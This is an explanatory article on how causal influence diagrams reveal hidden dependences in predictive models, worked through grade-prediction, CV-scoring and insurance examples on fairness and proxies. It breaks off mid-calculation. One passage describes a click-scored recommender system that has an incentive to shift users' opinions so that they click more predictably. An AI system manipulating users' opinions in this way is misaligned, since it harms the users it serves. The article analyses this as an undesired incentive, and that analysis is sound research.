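# Hidden incentives from unobserved causes in predictive models

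## How a prediction task is drawn as a causal diagram

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that uses some facts about a new case to guess another. Developers usually train such models mainly for accuracy. A model trained this way can come to depend on a factor that it was never given and that nobody wanted it to use, because that factor influenced the facts the model does receive. Causal influence diagrams, a type of graph that grew out of the study of human decision-making, let a designer look for such dependences before training the model.

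Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The university wants the predictions to be accurate and not to treat applicants differently by race or gender. The model receives each applicant's high school and gender, but not race. In this invented cohort, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the education the student gets, and the education influences the university grade. Gender has no effect on any of these.

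```
Race ──> High school ──> Education ──> Grade
              │                          │
              v                          v
Gender ──> Predicted grade ─────────> Accuracy
```

Each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. Race can affect the predicted grade through the high school, even though race is not an input to the model. The arrows are assumptions, and a real university would have to argue for each one. Someone might reasonably object, for instance, that gender affects grades through choice of subject.

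### Why a prediction counts as a decision

It sounds odd to call a predicted grade a decision, since nobody deliberates over it. The formal situation is the same, though: a rule has to pick one output from a range, using limited information, and a number then measures how good the pick was. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, that number comes from the loss function, the formula that penalises errors. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, draw the whole arrangement as one graph. The prediction is the decision, and a further node computes the score from the prediction and the target, which here is the recorded grade. With squared error the score is

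U = −(grade − prediction)²

and with zero-one loss it is 0 for an exact match and −1 for anything else. The minus signs turn small errors into high scores.

One decision node is enough for a whole data set because training selects a single rule, which the model applies to every applicant.

### Variables, functions and noise

The diagram is based on a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model consists of a set of variables, a function and a noise term for each variable, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. Each function computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and its noise term. The noise terms are the only source of randomness, so their values determine the values of all the variables. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly.

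A small version of the grade example, with numbers made up for illustration, could look like this:

- Race is 0 or 1, with equal probability.
- High school (0 or 1) equals race, except that noise flips it for 20% of students.
- Education (0 for weaker, 1 for stronger) equals high school, except that noise flips it for 10% of students.
- Grade = 60 + 10 × education + noise, where the noise averages zero.
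- Gender is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and appears in none of the other functions.

The definition also requires the noise terms to be independent of one another. For example, the unlisted factors that influence which school a student attends must be unrelated to those that affect the student's grade. If they are related, the diagram can be misleading.

An intervention, usually written do(X = x), replaces the function for one variable X with a constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Intervening on a variable differs from learning its value, as *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) shows with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on half the time and strongly affects whether the grass is healthy. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 50% to 90%, but transplanting healthy grass into the garden leaves it at 50%, because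 new turf does not switch on a sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on does produce healthy grass 90% of the time.

The same is true of schools in the toy model. Among students at school 1, 80% have race 1. If the authorities sent every student to school 1, the share with race 1 would be 50%, since changing schools does not change a student's race. The share with the stronger education would rise to 90%.

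Arrows with probabilities attached would be enough for questions like these. The functions and noise terms are needed for questions about one particular case, such as whether this applicant's prediction would have been the same had the applicant's race been different. Answering such a counterfactual question means holding the case's noise terms at the values they must have had, given how it actually turned out, and then changing one variable. Experiments on a population cannot always settle these questions, as Carey shows with a pair of sprinkler models, simplified here. In one town, nine lawns in ten are healthy only with water and the tenth is healthy only without it. In another town, eight lawns in ten are healthy only with water, one is healthy whatever happens and one dies whatever happens. In both towns, sprinkling every lawn leaves 90% of them healthy, and sprinkling none leaves 10%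 healthy. But among healthy lawns whose sprinklers were on, none in the first town would have been healthy with the sprinkler off, while one in nine in the second town would have been.

### Three kinds of node, and what "observed" means

A causal influence diagram is the graph of such a model with its nodes sorted into types. Structure nodes, sometimes called chance nodes, represent features of the world, and each has a function that the designer cannot choose. Race, gender, high school, education and grade are structure nodes. The decision node, usually drawn as a rectangle, is the predicted grade, and it has no function until training supplies one. The utility node, drawn as a diamond or an octagon, is accuracy. It takes numerical values, and by convention no arrows leave it.

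Arrows into the decision node mark the information available when the system produces its output. A variable is "observed" if and only if it has an arrow into the prediction. Race is therefore unobserved if the predictor does not receive it, even if the university has every applicant's race on file. The grade is also unobserved, although the university must have recorded past students' grades to score the model during training. Gender is observed, even if the trained model ignores it.

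Usage of "observed" varies in the literature. Many writers on causal models apply it to every named variable in the model, as opposed to the noise terms. Ashurst and colleagues define it this way for their structural causal models, even though they also discuss sensitive attributes that the predictor has no access to. From here on, an unobserved cause is one the predictor does not receive, regardless of what anyone else knows about it.

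Training produces a rule, which supplies the missing function at the decision node. The diagram and its functions then make up an ordinary structural causal model, so one can intervene on a variable such as race and work out the effect on the predicted grade.

### Optimal predictors and incentives

An optimal predictor is a rule from inputs to predictions that gets the best expected score available with those inputs. In symbols, it is a rule π that maximises E[U], the average of the score over the whole population. For squared error the best rule is easy to find. For an applicant with given inputs, the expected squared error of a prediction p is

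E[(grade − p)²] = variance of the grade + (average grade − p)²

where the variance and the average are those of applicants with the same inputs. Nothing the predictor does can reduce the variance term. The other term vanishes when p equals the average. In the toy model, 90% of students from school 1 get the stronger education, so their average grade is 60 + 10 × 0.9 = 69, and students from school 0 average 61. The optimal predictor therefore returns 69 for one school and 61 for the other. Gender makes no difference, since men and women from the same school have the same average.

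Ashurst and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, another common loss function, also rewards predicting the expected value of the target. Zero-one loss instead rewards predicting the most likely value. The optimal prediction also depends on the inputs. A predictor that received education directly would do better by returning 70 or 60.

An incentive is a property that all optimal predictors in a given setup share. Suppose the university wanted only a forecast of pass or fail, scored with zero-one loss, and exactly half the students from one school passed. A predictor that answered "pass" for the women from that school and "fail" for the men would score as well as any other. Some optimal predictors would therefore depend on gender and others would not, so there would be no incentive to depend on gender. In the squared-error version, there is an incentive to depend on high school, because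 a predictor that ignored it would have to give everyone 65 and would lose accuracy.

An incentive here is a fact about which predictors score best, and it doesn't imply that the model wants anything. The optimal grade predictor above, for example, is only a table with two entries, 69 and 61. Carey separates incentives from intent on similar grounds, because the definitions of intent refer to a model of what the agent believes, whereas those of incentives refer to a model of the world as it is.

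The concept offers a way to anticipate a system's behaviour without examining its internals. According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), the analysis needs no details of how the system was built, only the assumption that it is capable enough to find what scores well. Carey, Langlois and colleagues call the resulting predictions imperfect. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, list limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm among the other forces that shape behaviour. A poorly trained grade predictor might depend on gender because of an accident in a small data set, with no incentive to do so, or might miss a pattern that an optimal predictor would exploit. Incentives should predict a system's behaviour more accurately when it is better trained.

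### From advising people to anticipating machines

Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and tried to measure the value of the information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Decision trees, the older tool, give every sequence of events its own branch, and there were far too many possible sequences in the region. The analysts wanted smaller trees with fewer probabilities to estimate, and they found that the diagrams also made it easier to talk to experts and policy makers. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, present the method as one that computers can process and people without technical training can read. Artificial intelligence researchers also adopted it, and Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence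 of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, described its impact on the field as substantial.

In decision analysis, the diagrams helped people make good choices. From 2019, a group of researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, used them to predict what a trained system would do. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked which variables would improve a system's score if it could observe them, and which if it could control them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) found these definitions too broad. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program always has an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it cannot bring that about. The 2020 paper instead defined incentives by what an optimal system's output responds to and what the system can affect to its own advantage. The 2021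 paper with the grade example combined the two lines of work.

The new use also requires more of the arrows to be causal. In a traditional influence diagram, only the arrows leading onward from the decision need to be, because a decision-maker mainly wants to know what each choice would bring about. The other arrows may represent mere correlation. But race and high school are upstream of the predicted grade, and how the prediction would change if race were different is a causal question about that part of the diagram. The newer name therefore includes the word "causal", and every arrow in the diagram must represent a causal relationship.

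The 2021 paper's second running example is a recommender system that chooses posts to show a user and is scored on the user's clicks. The user's original opinions influence a model of those opinions, which the system uses to pick the posts. The posts then influence the user's opinions, and the altered opinions influence the clicks. The system is under pressure to depend on the original opinions, as its designers intend, because they want posts that suit the user. It is also under pressure to change the opinions, since a user in an emotional state may click more predictably, and the designers don't want this. Everitt and colleagues detect pressure to change a variable by looking for a directed path from the decision through the variable to the score, such as the path from posts through altered opinions to clicks. In the grade diagram, the only arrow out of the prediction goes to accuracy.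 The predictor cannot alter a student's race, school or grade, so it can only be under pressure to depend on these variables, and hidden incentives in predictive models are pressures of this kind.

### Open and blocked paths

To work out what a predictor gains from an input, we need to know which variables carry information about which others. Influence only follows the direction of the arrows, but information can also travel against them. For example, rain makes the ground wet, so wet ground is evidence of rain. A path for information can therefore follow some arrows forwards and others backwards, and whether it is open depends on what is already known. Longer paths are made of three basic patterns.

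In a chain, each event causes the next. For example, a burglar sets off an alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. A homeowner who is away and gets the call has reason to suspect a burglar, but one who already hears the alarm learns nothing more about burglars from the call. Knowing about the alarm blocks the path from burglar to call, which is otherwise open.

Exercise is a **common cause** of a high step count on a fitness tracker and dirty gym clothes. Anyone who sees the laundry basket can guess that the step count is high, although neither affects the other. If they already know how much the person exercised, seeing the laundry doesn't help them predict the step count. Here too, knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

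**Common effect.** This pattern is the reverse, because the path is blocked until someone learns whether the alarm has rung. The alarm responds to small earthquakes as well as to burglars, and the two are independent. Suppose that each occurs on one night in a hundred and that the alarm rings whenever at least one of them does. The alarm then rings on 1.99% of nights, and on a night when it rings the probability of a burglar is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50%. If the homeowner then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, that probability drops back to 1%, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Learning the common effect has made two independent causes informative about each other. Learning a consequence of the common effect, such as the call from the security company, also opens the path.

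Giving a predictor an extra input can open a path as easily as block one. For example, a college might give scholarships to applicants with high marks and to applicants from poor families, where marks and family income are otherwise unrelated. A predictor that receives only the marks has no information about income. If the predictor also receives scholarship status, low marks together with a scholarship are strong evidence of a poor family.

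In general, a path is open, given a set of known variables, if every common effect along it is known or has a known consequence, and no other intermediate variable along it is known. Two variables are d-connected (the "d" stands for "directional") if there is an open path between them, and d-separated if there is none. D-separated variables are independent, given what is known, in every model that fits the graph, so the lack of an open path is firm evidence of independence if the diagram is right. If two variables are d-connected, at least one model that fits the graph makes them dependent. Carey notes that almost all such models do, except where the numbers happen to cancel, so an open path strongly suggests dependence but doesn't guarantee it.

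In the grade diagram, every path from gender to the grade passes through a common effect, either the predicted grade or the accuracy, and neither is available before the prediction is made. Gender therefore carries no information about the grade. Race does, through high school and education, but the predictor receives the high school as an input. Knowing the school blocks this path, so adding race can't make the prediction more accurate. The prediction still depends on the school, and the school depends on race, so a change in an applicant's race could change the predicted grade. Testing for this kind of dependence requires following the arrows from race to the prediction as well as the flow of information to the grade.

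## How to find the hidden causes an accurate predictor responds to

A hidden cause can affect an optimal prediction only through an input that is worth using. Everitt and colleagues turn this idea into a check that needs a diagram but no data. It has three steps:

1. Test whether each input is requisite, meaning that, judged by the diagram alone, it may still improve the score once the other inputs are known.
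2. Delete the arrows into the prediction from the inputs that fail the test. The graph that remains is the minimal reduction.
3. In the minimal reduction, look for a directed path (one that follows the arrows all the way) from the hidden cause to the prediction.

A "world" is any choice of functions and noise terms that fits a diagram. If there is a path in step 3, every optimal predictor depends on the hidden cause in at least one world. If there is no path, every world has an optimal predictor that does not depend on the hidden cause.

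In the grade diagram, high school passes the test but gender fails it, so we remove only the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so an accurate predictor may depend on race even though race is not one of its inputs.

### Testing an input

An input X is non-requisite if there is no open path between X and the score, given the prediction and all the other inputs. Write D for the prediction, Pa(D) for the set of inputs and U for the score. The condition is then

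X ⊥ U | {D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {X}

where ⊥ stands for d-separation and "\ {X}" for leaving X out of the set. Every other input is requisite.

The prediction has to be among the known variables because every input can affect the score trivially, by changing the prediction. Holding the prediction fixed tests only whether the input carries information about the target. Knowing the prediction also opens paths between the inputs, because it is their common effect, but each path leads directly to another input, which is also known and blocks it.

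For high school, the known variables are gender and the predicted grade. The path from high school through education and grade to accuracy contains neither of them, so it is open and high school is requisite. For gender, the known variables are high school and the predicted grade. Gender's only arrow leads to the predicted grade. Knowing the predicted grade blocks the path that continues to accuracy, and knowing high school blocks the path that turns back through it, so gender is non-requisite.

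A fitness app in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues shows how the test can discard an input that looks useful. The app recommends a daily calorie intake, and its score is the user's fitness. It receives a step count from a tracker and an estimate of the distance walked, which is the step count times 0.8 metres. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the app cannot measure. Activity influences both the step count and fitness, so the step count is requisite. The distance is non-requisite because it is linked to activity only through the step count, which the app already has. A directed path still runs from activity through the step count to the recommendation, so the app will respond to a hidden cause, as its designers want in this case.

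Everitt and colleagues prove that all the non-requisite arrows in a diagram can be removed together without lowering the best achievable score. Suppose the university recorded each applicant's high school twice, once by name and once as a code derived from the name. Dropping either input alone would not reduce accuracy, so an analyst who relied on such measurements might drop both and lose all the information the school provides about the grade. The graphical test removes the code but keeps the name, because the path from the code to the grade runs through the name, which blocks it, while the path from the name to the grade avoids the code and stays open.

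The set of known variables is easy to get wrong. In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013, first released in 1999), Nielsen and Jensen wanted to find the past observations that a decision-maker could ignore, so that computers could work with smaller tables. One of their rules counts a variable X as required if it has an open path to a relevant utility, given everything known at the time of the decision. If X is an input, "everything known" includes X itself. Applied to high school, the rule therefore checks whether the school adds any information about accuracy once the school is already known, and it adds none.

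Taken literally, the rule would discard high school, and it would discard any other input in any diagram for the same reason. Someone who used it on the grade predictor would delete both arrows and conclude that race could not affect the prediction. Nielsen and Jensen probably meant to leave X out, because variables that the decision-maker observes count as required in their worked examples.

### Value of information and response incentives

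For a hidden cause such as race, we can ask whether the predictor would do better if it could see race, and whether its prediction changes when race changes. The answers can differ for a variable that is not an input, but they are closely linked for an input, because an input that improves the best possible score must also change the output of every optimal predictor.

The first question is about value of information, the gain in best achievable score from letting the predictor see a variable. If V* stands for the highest expected score that any rule can reach, then

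value of information of X = V*(with an arrow from X to D) − V*(without it).

For a variable that is already an input, the value of information is the loss from taking it away. The definition does not apply to anything downstream of the prediction, because a predictor cannot receive the consequences of its own output as inputs. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, introduced the concept in 1966.

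Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite after adding an arrow from X to the prediction. "Admits" means the value is positive in at least one world that fits the diagram.

The second question needs counterfactuals. Let ε stand for the values of all the noise terms in one particular case. A predictor responds to X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some ε for which

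D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where D(ε) is the actual prediction in that case and D_x(ε) is the prediction after the intervention. X has a response incentive if every optimal predictor responds to it. One case in which the output changes is enough.

The intervention comes after training, so the system cannot revise its rule in response, although the fixed rule may well produce a different output, as Everitt and colleagues explain in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. For an applicant to the university, this means changing their race, working out which school they would then have attended, and putting that school into the same trained rule.

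By the second theorem, a diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the prediction. Carey and colleagues had stated an equivalent criterion in 2020 without the minimal reduction. It requires a directed path from X to a requisite input and a directed path from the prediction to the score. The path from the prediction to the score always exists for a model trained for accuracy.

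Only the second theorem requires the arrows to be causal. If the arrow between race and high school were reversed, so that attending a school determined a student's race, the diagram could still fit the same data and would give the same results about the value of information. But race would no longer have a directed path to the prediction, so the response incentive would disappear. No amount of data on race, schools and grades could distinguish the two diagrams, so the university has to rely on what it knows about how students come to attend their schools.

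### Why the criteria hold

Everitt and colleagues show that both criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the diagram has no suitable path, no world that fits the diagram has the incentive. Completeness means that if there is a suitable path, at least one world that fits the diagram has the incentive, so the diagram alone cannot rule it out.

The criterion can indicate a possible incentive where none actually exists. If both schools had the same pass rate, the best prediction of passing would be the same for every applicant, so there would be no incentive to respond to race. The criterion would still indicate a possible incentive because the diagram doesn't include pass rates. Determining whether the incentive exists requires numbers such as these.

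The proof of soundness for response incentives starts from any optimal predictor. If it uses gender, a non-requisite input, we can build a second predictor that treats every applicant as a woman. Given the high school, gender carries no information about the grade, so a prediction that is best for women from a school is also best for men from that school. The second predictor therefore scores as well as the first. Removing the other non-requisite inputs in the same way leaves an optimal predictor that uses only requisite ones. If a hidden cause has no directed path to any requisite input, changing it cannot change anything this predictor uses, so the output stays the same. A response incentive requires every optimal predictor to respond to the cause, so this predictor rules it out.

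To prove completeness, one has to show that for every diagram with the path, there is a world with the incentive. For the grade diagram, a small artificial example is enough. Race, school, education and grade are numbers that can be −1, 0 or 1. Race is always 1. A fair coin gives −1 or 1, and the school equals race times the coin. Education copies the school, the grade copies education, and the score is the grade times the prediction. The best rule is to predict the school's number, which always matches the coin and scores 1. If race is set to 0, every student's school becomes 0, so the prediction can no longer vary with the coin. Since it matched the coin in every case before, it must change for at least one side of the coin. Every optimal predictor therefore responds to race.

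This work is needed because an open path implies only that two variables are dependent in some world, and dependence alone isn't enough. For example, two schools might have the same average grade but a much wider spread of grades at one of them. The school then carries information about the score, because predictions for the more varied school will have larger errors. But under squared error the best prediction is the average, which is the same for both schools, so seeing the school doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues find this gap in the argument by Nielsen and Jensen, who show that the utility can depend on X and conclude that X is required. A valid proof needs a world in which the best score itself changes. Everitt and colleagues note that two other research teams independently proved the result for value of information in 2020.

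These theorems cover a single decision, which is enough for an ordinary predictive model. Some systems make several decisions, as when one model shortlists applicants and another ranks those who remain. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the first theorem to diagrams in which one can always choose an optimal rule for a decision without knowing the rules that earlier decisions followed. The theory is less developed for other diagrams. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, examined a proposed criterion with several conditions for ruling out an observation. They proved for some of these conditions that an observation can matter when the condition fails, and left the others open.

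### The grade example in numbers

Suppose the university only wants the probability that an applicant will pass, and scores the predictor by squared error, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The applicants are split equally between two racial groups. In group 1, 80% attended a good high school, and in group 0, 40% did. The pass rate is 90% for students from good high schools and 50% for the rest, whatever their race. These figures are invented.

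For applicants who pass with probability p, the best prediction is p, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p). This comes to 0.09 for the good school and 0.25 for the other. Overall, 60% of applicants attended the good school, so the average error of the best predictor is

0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.154.

The average prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for group 1 and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 for group 0. These are also the two groups' true pass rates.

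Different inputs give different optimal predictors. Gender can be left out, since it makes no difference to any of them.

| Inputs | Best predictions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.154 |
| High school and race | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.154 |
| Neither | 0.74 for everyone | 0.192 |
| Race | 0.82 or 0.66 | 0.186 |

When high school is already an input, race has no value of information, because students from the same school have the same pass rate whichever group they belong to. Race does still have a response incentive. To measure the effect, we need to know which applicants would have attended a different school if their race had been different. One simple possibility is that each applicant has a rank drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of race. Members of group 1 attend the good school if their rank is below 0.8, and members of group 0 if it is below 0.4.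 Applicants with ranks between 0.4 and 0.8, who are 40% of all applicants, then attend the good school only if they are in group 1. A change of race would switch their prediction between 0.9 and 0.5.

Other functions would produce the same attendance rates but a different share of affected applicants. The share must be at least 40%, because the two attendance rates are 40 percentage points apart, and it could be as high as 80%. In every case there is a response incentive on race, because under squared error each school has only one best prediction.

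The university can remove the incentive by taking away the high school input, as Everitt and colleagues propose. Race then has no directed path to the prediction, so no predictor that fits the new diagram can respond to it. But race now has value of information, which it didn't have before. Seeing it would reduce the error from 0.1924 to 0.1860.

The reversal occurs because both concepts depend on whether the predictor receives the school. If it does, race can influence the prediction through the school but provides no further information about the grade. Without the school, race can no longer influence the prediction, but knowing it would help the predictor infer the missing information. The two concepts therefore don't both measure how much a predictor "uses" race. A check for value of information alone would have passed the original design, even though a change of race would alter the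 predictions for at least 40% of applicants.

In this example the redesign raises the error by a quarter, from 0.154 to 0.192, and the university can't rank its applicants because everyone is predicted at 0.74. The redesign may also be fragile. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can in effect gain access to a sensitive attribute through an unexpected correlation with one of its inputs. Here, an input that revealed nothing beyond an applicant's race could still reduce the error by up to 0.0064, so training would favour using it.

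The diagram does not show any of these magnitudes. If 41% of group 1 attended the good school instead of 80%, a change of race might affect as few as 1% of applicants, but the conclusion from the diagram would be the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

### Counterfactual fairness

A response incentive on race is close to a well-known definition of unfairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. For a sensitive attribute A with actual value a and any alternative value a′, they require that

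P(D = d under do(A = a′) | inputs, A = a) = P(D = d | inputs, A = a)

for every possible prediction d. The requirement applies to every combination of inputs and attribute that can occur.

In the version of the example with ranks, an applicant from group 0 who attended the other school must have a rank between 0.4 and 1. In group 1, they would have attended the good school if their rank was below 0.8, which has a probability of 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. Their actual prediction is 0.5, but their counterfactual prediction would be 0.9 with probability two thirds, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair. Race doesn't affect the prediction for applicants from group 0 who attended the good school, because their ranks are below 0.4 and they would have attended it in either group. But counterfactual fairness must hold for every individual, so it is violated if any applicant would be treated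 differently.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal predictors are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. The "only if" direction holds because, without a response incentive, some optimal predictor's output never changes when the attribute does, so that predictor is fair.

The other direction is more complicated because fairness is defined by comparing probabilities, while response is defined by comparing individual cases. Suppose half the students at each school pass, and zero-one loss makes "pass" and "fail" equally good answers for everyone. A predictor could toss a coin for each applicant, answering "pass" on heads for one school and on tails for the other. Everyone would have a 50% chance of each answer, so the predictor would be counterfactually fair. Yet changing an applicant's school would always reverse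 the answer. The proof replaces such a predictor with one that always gives the same answer, chosen from those the original picked between at random, such as "fail". The new predictor is just as accurate and doesn't respond to race. So whenever a fair optimal predictor exists, there is also an optimal predictor that doesn't respond to race, and therefore no response incentive.

The theorem applies to a particular world with all its functions specified, whereas the graphical criterion identifies what a diagram allows. An insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. The insurer can see a car's colour but not the driver's aggression. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer predicts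 accidents from colour alone, it will charge that race more, which is counterfactually unfair.

The predictor was unfair because race was withheld from it, and adding race as an input can fix this. Suppose, to simplify, that redness is a number equal to race plus aggression, and that the accident rate equals aggression plus noise. The best rule is then to predict redness minus race. Changing race from 0 to 1 raises redness by 1, but the rule also subtracts 1, so the prediction stays the same. The diagram still admits a response incentive on race, since race is now a requisite input. In this linear example, however, the effects along the two paths cancel, so the optimal predictor is fair.

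### Why gender escapes

Gender is an ancestor of the predicted grade, meaning that a directed path leads from gender to the prediction. In this case, the path is a single arrow. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence. A predictor can therefore be counterfactually unfair only towards attributes that are ancestors of its prediction. Race and gender are both ancestors in the grade diagram, so the predictor could be unfair towards either.

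The test shows what a predictor could do, and the response criterion shows which of those things would make it more accurate. For example, a predictor could add 0.05 to the prediction for every woman. That would be unfair, but it would also raise the average squared error by 0.00125 (0.05² for half the applicants), so optimizing for accuracy creates no incentive to do it. The minimal reduction leaves out the arrow from gender and keeps the path from race, so the university has an incentive problem only with race.

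In an example from Carey and colleagues, an insurer's model predicts recorded car accidents from a driver's marital status and home address. In this imaginary town, age affects the number of accidents, race affects where people live, and address affects how many of their accidents get recorded. Marital status affects none of these. The insurer regards age, race and marital status as sensitive. The model cannot respond to age, because age influences neither of its inputs. It could respond to marital status but has no incentive to. It has an incentive to respond to race, which influences address.

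People may disagree about whether this last incentive is a problem. Some would argue that address is a reasonable basis for estimating risk, even if race has influenced it. Researchers call a variable that makes such an influence acceptable a resolving variable. Carey and colleagues describe a more lenient test, in which an attribute creates an incentive to be unfair only if it has both value of information and a response incentive. The accident model passes this test for all three attributes. Age has value of information but no response incentive, race has a response incentive but no value of information, and marital status has neither.

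The grade predictor would also pass the lenient test, with or without the high school input. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper is stricter and treats the response incentive on race as sufficient reason to remove that input.

The best example of why value of information should also be considered comes from university admissions. A well-known study of the University of California, Berkeley, found that men were admitted at a higher rate than women because women had applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues (2019) imagine two universities that decide on applicants using only the department they apply to. One wants good students and the right number of them in each department. The other secretly wants to skew the balance between men and women, and uses the choice of department as a clue to gender. In both diagrams, gender influences the choice of department, which influences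 admission, so both allow a response incentive, but only the second university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender.

An outsider may not be able to find out a university's objective. A model's developers know what they are scoring it on, so they can draw the right diagram and check both properties. They still have to decide whether a high school or a home address is an acceptable route for the influence of race. The university in the grade example would pass the Berkeley test, because it gains nothing from learning an applicant's race once it knows the school. But its predictor would still give 0.5 to some applicants who would have received 0.9 if they had been born into the other group.

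## How a predictor guesses an attribute it was not given

Many withheld attributes, unlike race in the grade example, would improve a model's predictions if the model received them. If a designer withholds such an attribute and trains the model for accuracy, the remaining inputs become useful as evidence about the attribute, and the best predictions include a guess at it.

### The guess inside the best prediction

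In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, an employer trains a model to score CVs the way human reviewers do. The model's only input is the applicant's degree, which is either maths or statistics. The reviewers value the two degrees equally and start everyone at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the maths graduates, and women make up 80% of the statistics graduates.

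Under squared error, the best score for a degree is the average that the reviewers gave to people who hold it. Men get 6 and women get 4, so the model's scores are

maths: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The model marks statistics down by 1.2 points, although no reviewer prefers one degree to the other.

The same sum works for any inputs x, target Y and withheld attribute A. The best prediction under squared error is the average of Y among people with inputs x, and we can split that average by the values a that the attribute might take:

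E[Y | x] = Σₐ E[Y | x, a] · P(a | x)

The first factor is what the best predictor would have returned if it had also received A. The second factor is the guess, which is the probability of each value of A given the inputs. The formula follows from the rules of probability and needs no causal assumptions. The model doesn't have to work out the probability as a separate step. For example, a trained CV model can go straight from "maths" to 5.6.

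The guess makes a difference only if E[Y | x, a] varies with a and P(a | x) varies with x. If E[Y | x, a] is the same for every a, as with race once the high school is known, the probabilities add up to 1 and drop out of the prediction. If P(a | x) is the same for every x, everyone gets the same guess. For example, if women had made up half of each degree's graduates, both degrees would have scored 5.

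The formula also gives the cost of withholding the attribute. Suppose A has two values. Let p be the probability of one of them given x, and let d be the difference between the two groups' average targets at x. Supplying A would then reduce the expected squared error at x by

p(1 − p)d²

For either degree this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64. If 99% of maths graduates were men, the saving for that degree would be only 0.04, because the degree would already reveal almost everyone's gender. A small value of information can therefore mean either that an attribute is irrelevant to the target or that the other inputs already reveal it. A developer who added gender to a model and saw no improvement could be badly wrong to conclude that gender had played no part in the predictions.

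### What happens to the weights in a linear model

Suppose that the target depends on one input and the withheld attribute:

Y = βX + γA + noise

Let δ be the slope of A on X, meaning how much the average of A rises when X rises by one. Then A equals δX plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with X. Substituting this into the first equation, and leaving out constants, gives

Y = (β + γδ)X + γ × remainder + noise

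When the developer drops A, the weight on X changes from β to β + γδ. Econometricians call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It biases estimates of X's own contribution to Y, but a model that predicts Y from X alone is most accurate with this changed weight.

In the CV example, let X be 1 for maths and 0 for statistics, and let A be 1 for men and −1 for women. β = 0 because the reviewers value the degrees equally, and γ = 1. The average of A is 0.6 among maths graduates and −0.6 among statistics graduates, so δ = 1.2. The weight on the degree is therefore 0 + 1 × 1.2 = 1.2, which is the gap between 5.6 and 4.4.

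The extra term can also shrink a weight. In the simplified red-car example, the accident rate was redness minus race plus noise, so β = 1 and γ = −1. If race and aggression have the same variance, δ is one half, and an insurer that drops race gives redness a weight of one half instead of 1.

An auditor who has the attribute can estimate γδ by fitting the model with and without it and comparing the weights on X. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) traces this method of detecting proxies back at least to a US Federal Trade Commission report and shows how it can mislead. Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, might give either input a weight of 1 without the other, but 0.5 to each when both are included. Each input then looks like a proxy for the other, and deciding which one matters requires knowledge of the subject.

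The statistics of the comparison are easy to get wrong too. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied the comparison to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula treats the two fitted weights as independent estimates. But both come from the same prices, so their errors tend to be positively correlated, and the formula overstates the uncertainty in their difference. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers. With the corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant at all 34, and at 16 of them it also exceeded the threshold for proxy discrimination. The data describe zip codes rather than individual customers and rely on estimates of race, so Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of the method, not a finding against any one insurer.

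### A reasonable input with an unreasonable effect

Ashurst and colleagues argue that an auditor of the CV model would be wrong to approve the path from gender through degree to the score just because a degree is reasonable to consider, since the model gives the degree more weight than the reviewers did. They measure the excess with path-specific effects. A path-specific effect is the average change in a variable when we switch the attribute from one value to another but let the change travel only along chosen paths. Everything off those paths behaves as if the attribute had kept its original value.

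Suppose the two degrees are equally common, so that 80% of men and 20% of women study maths. Switching from men to women along the path through the degree moves the average predicted score from

0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 5.36 to 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 4.64

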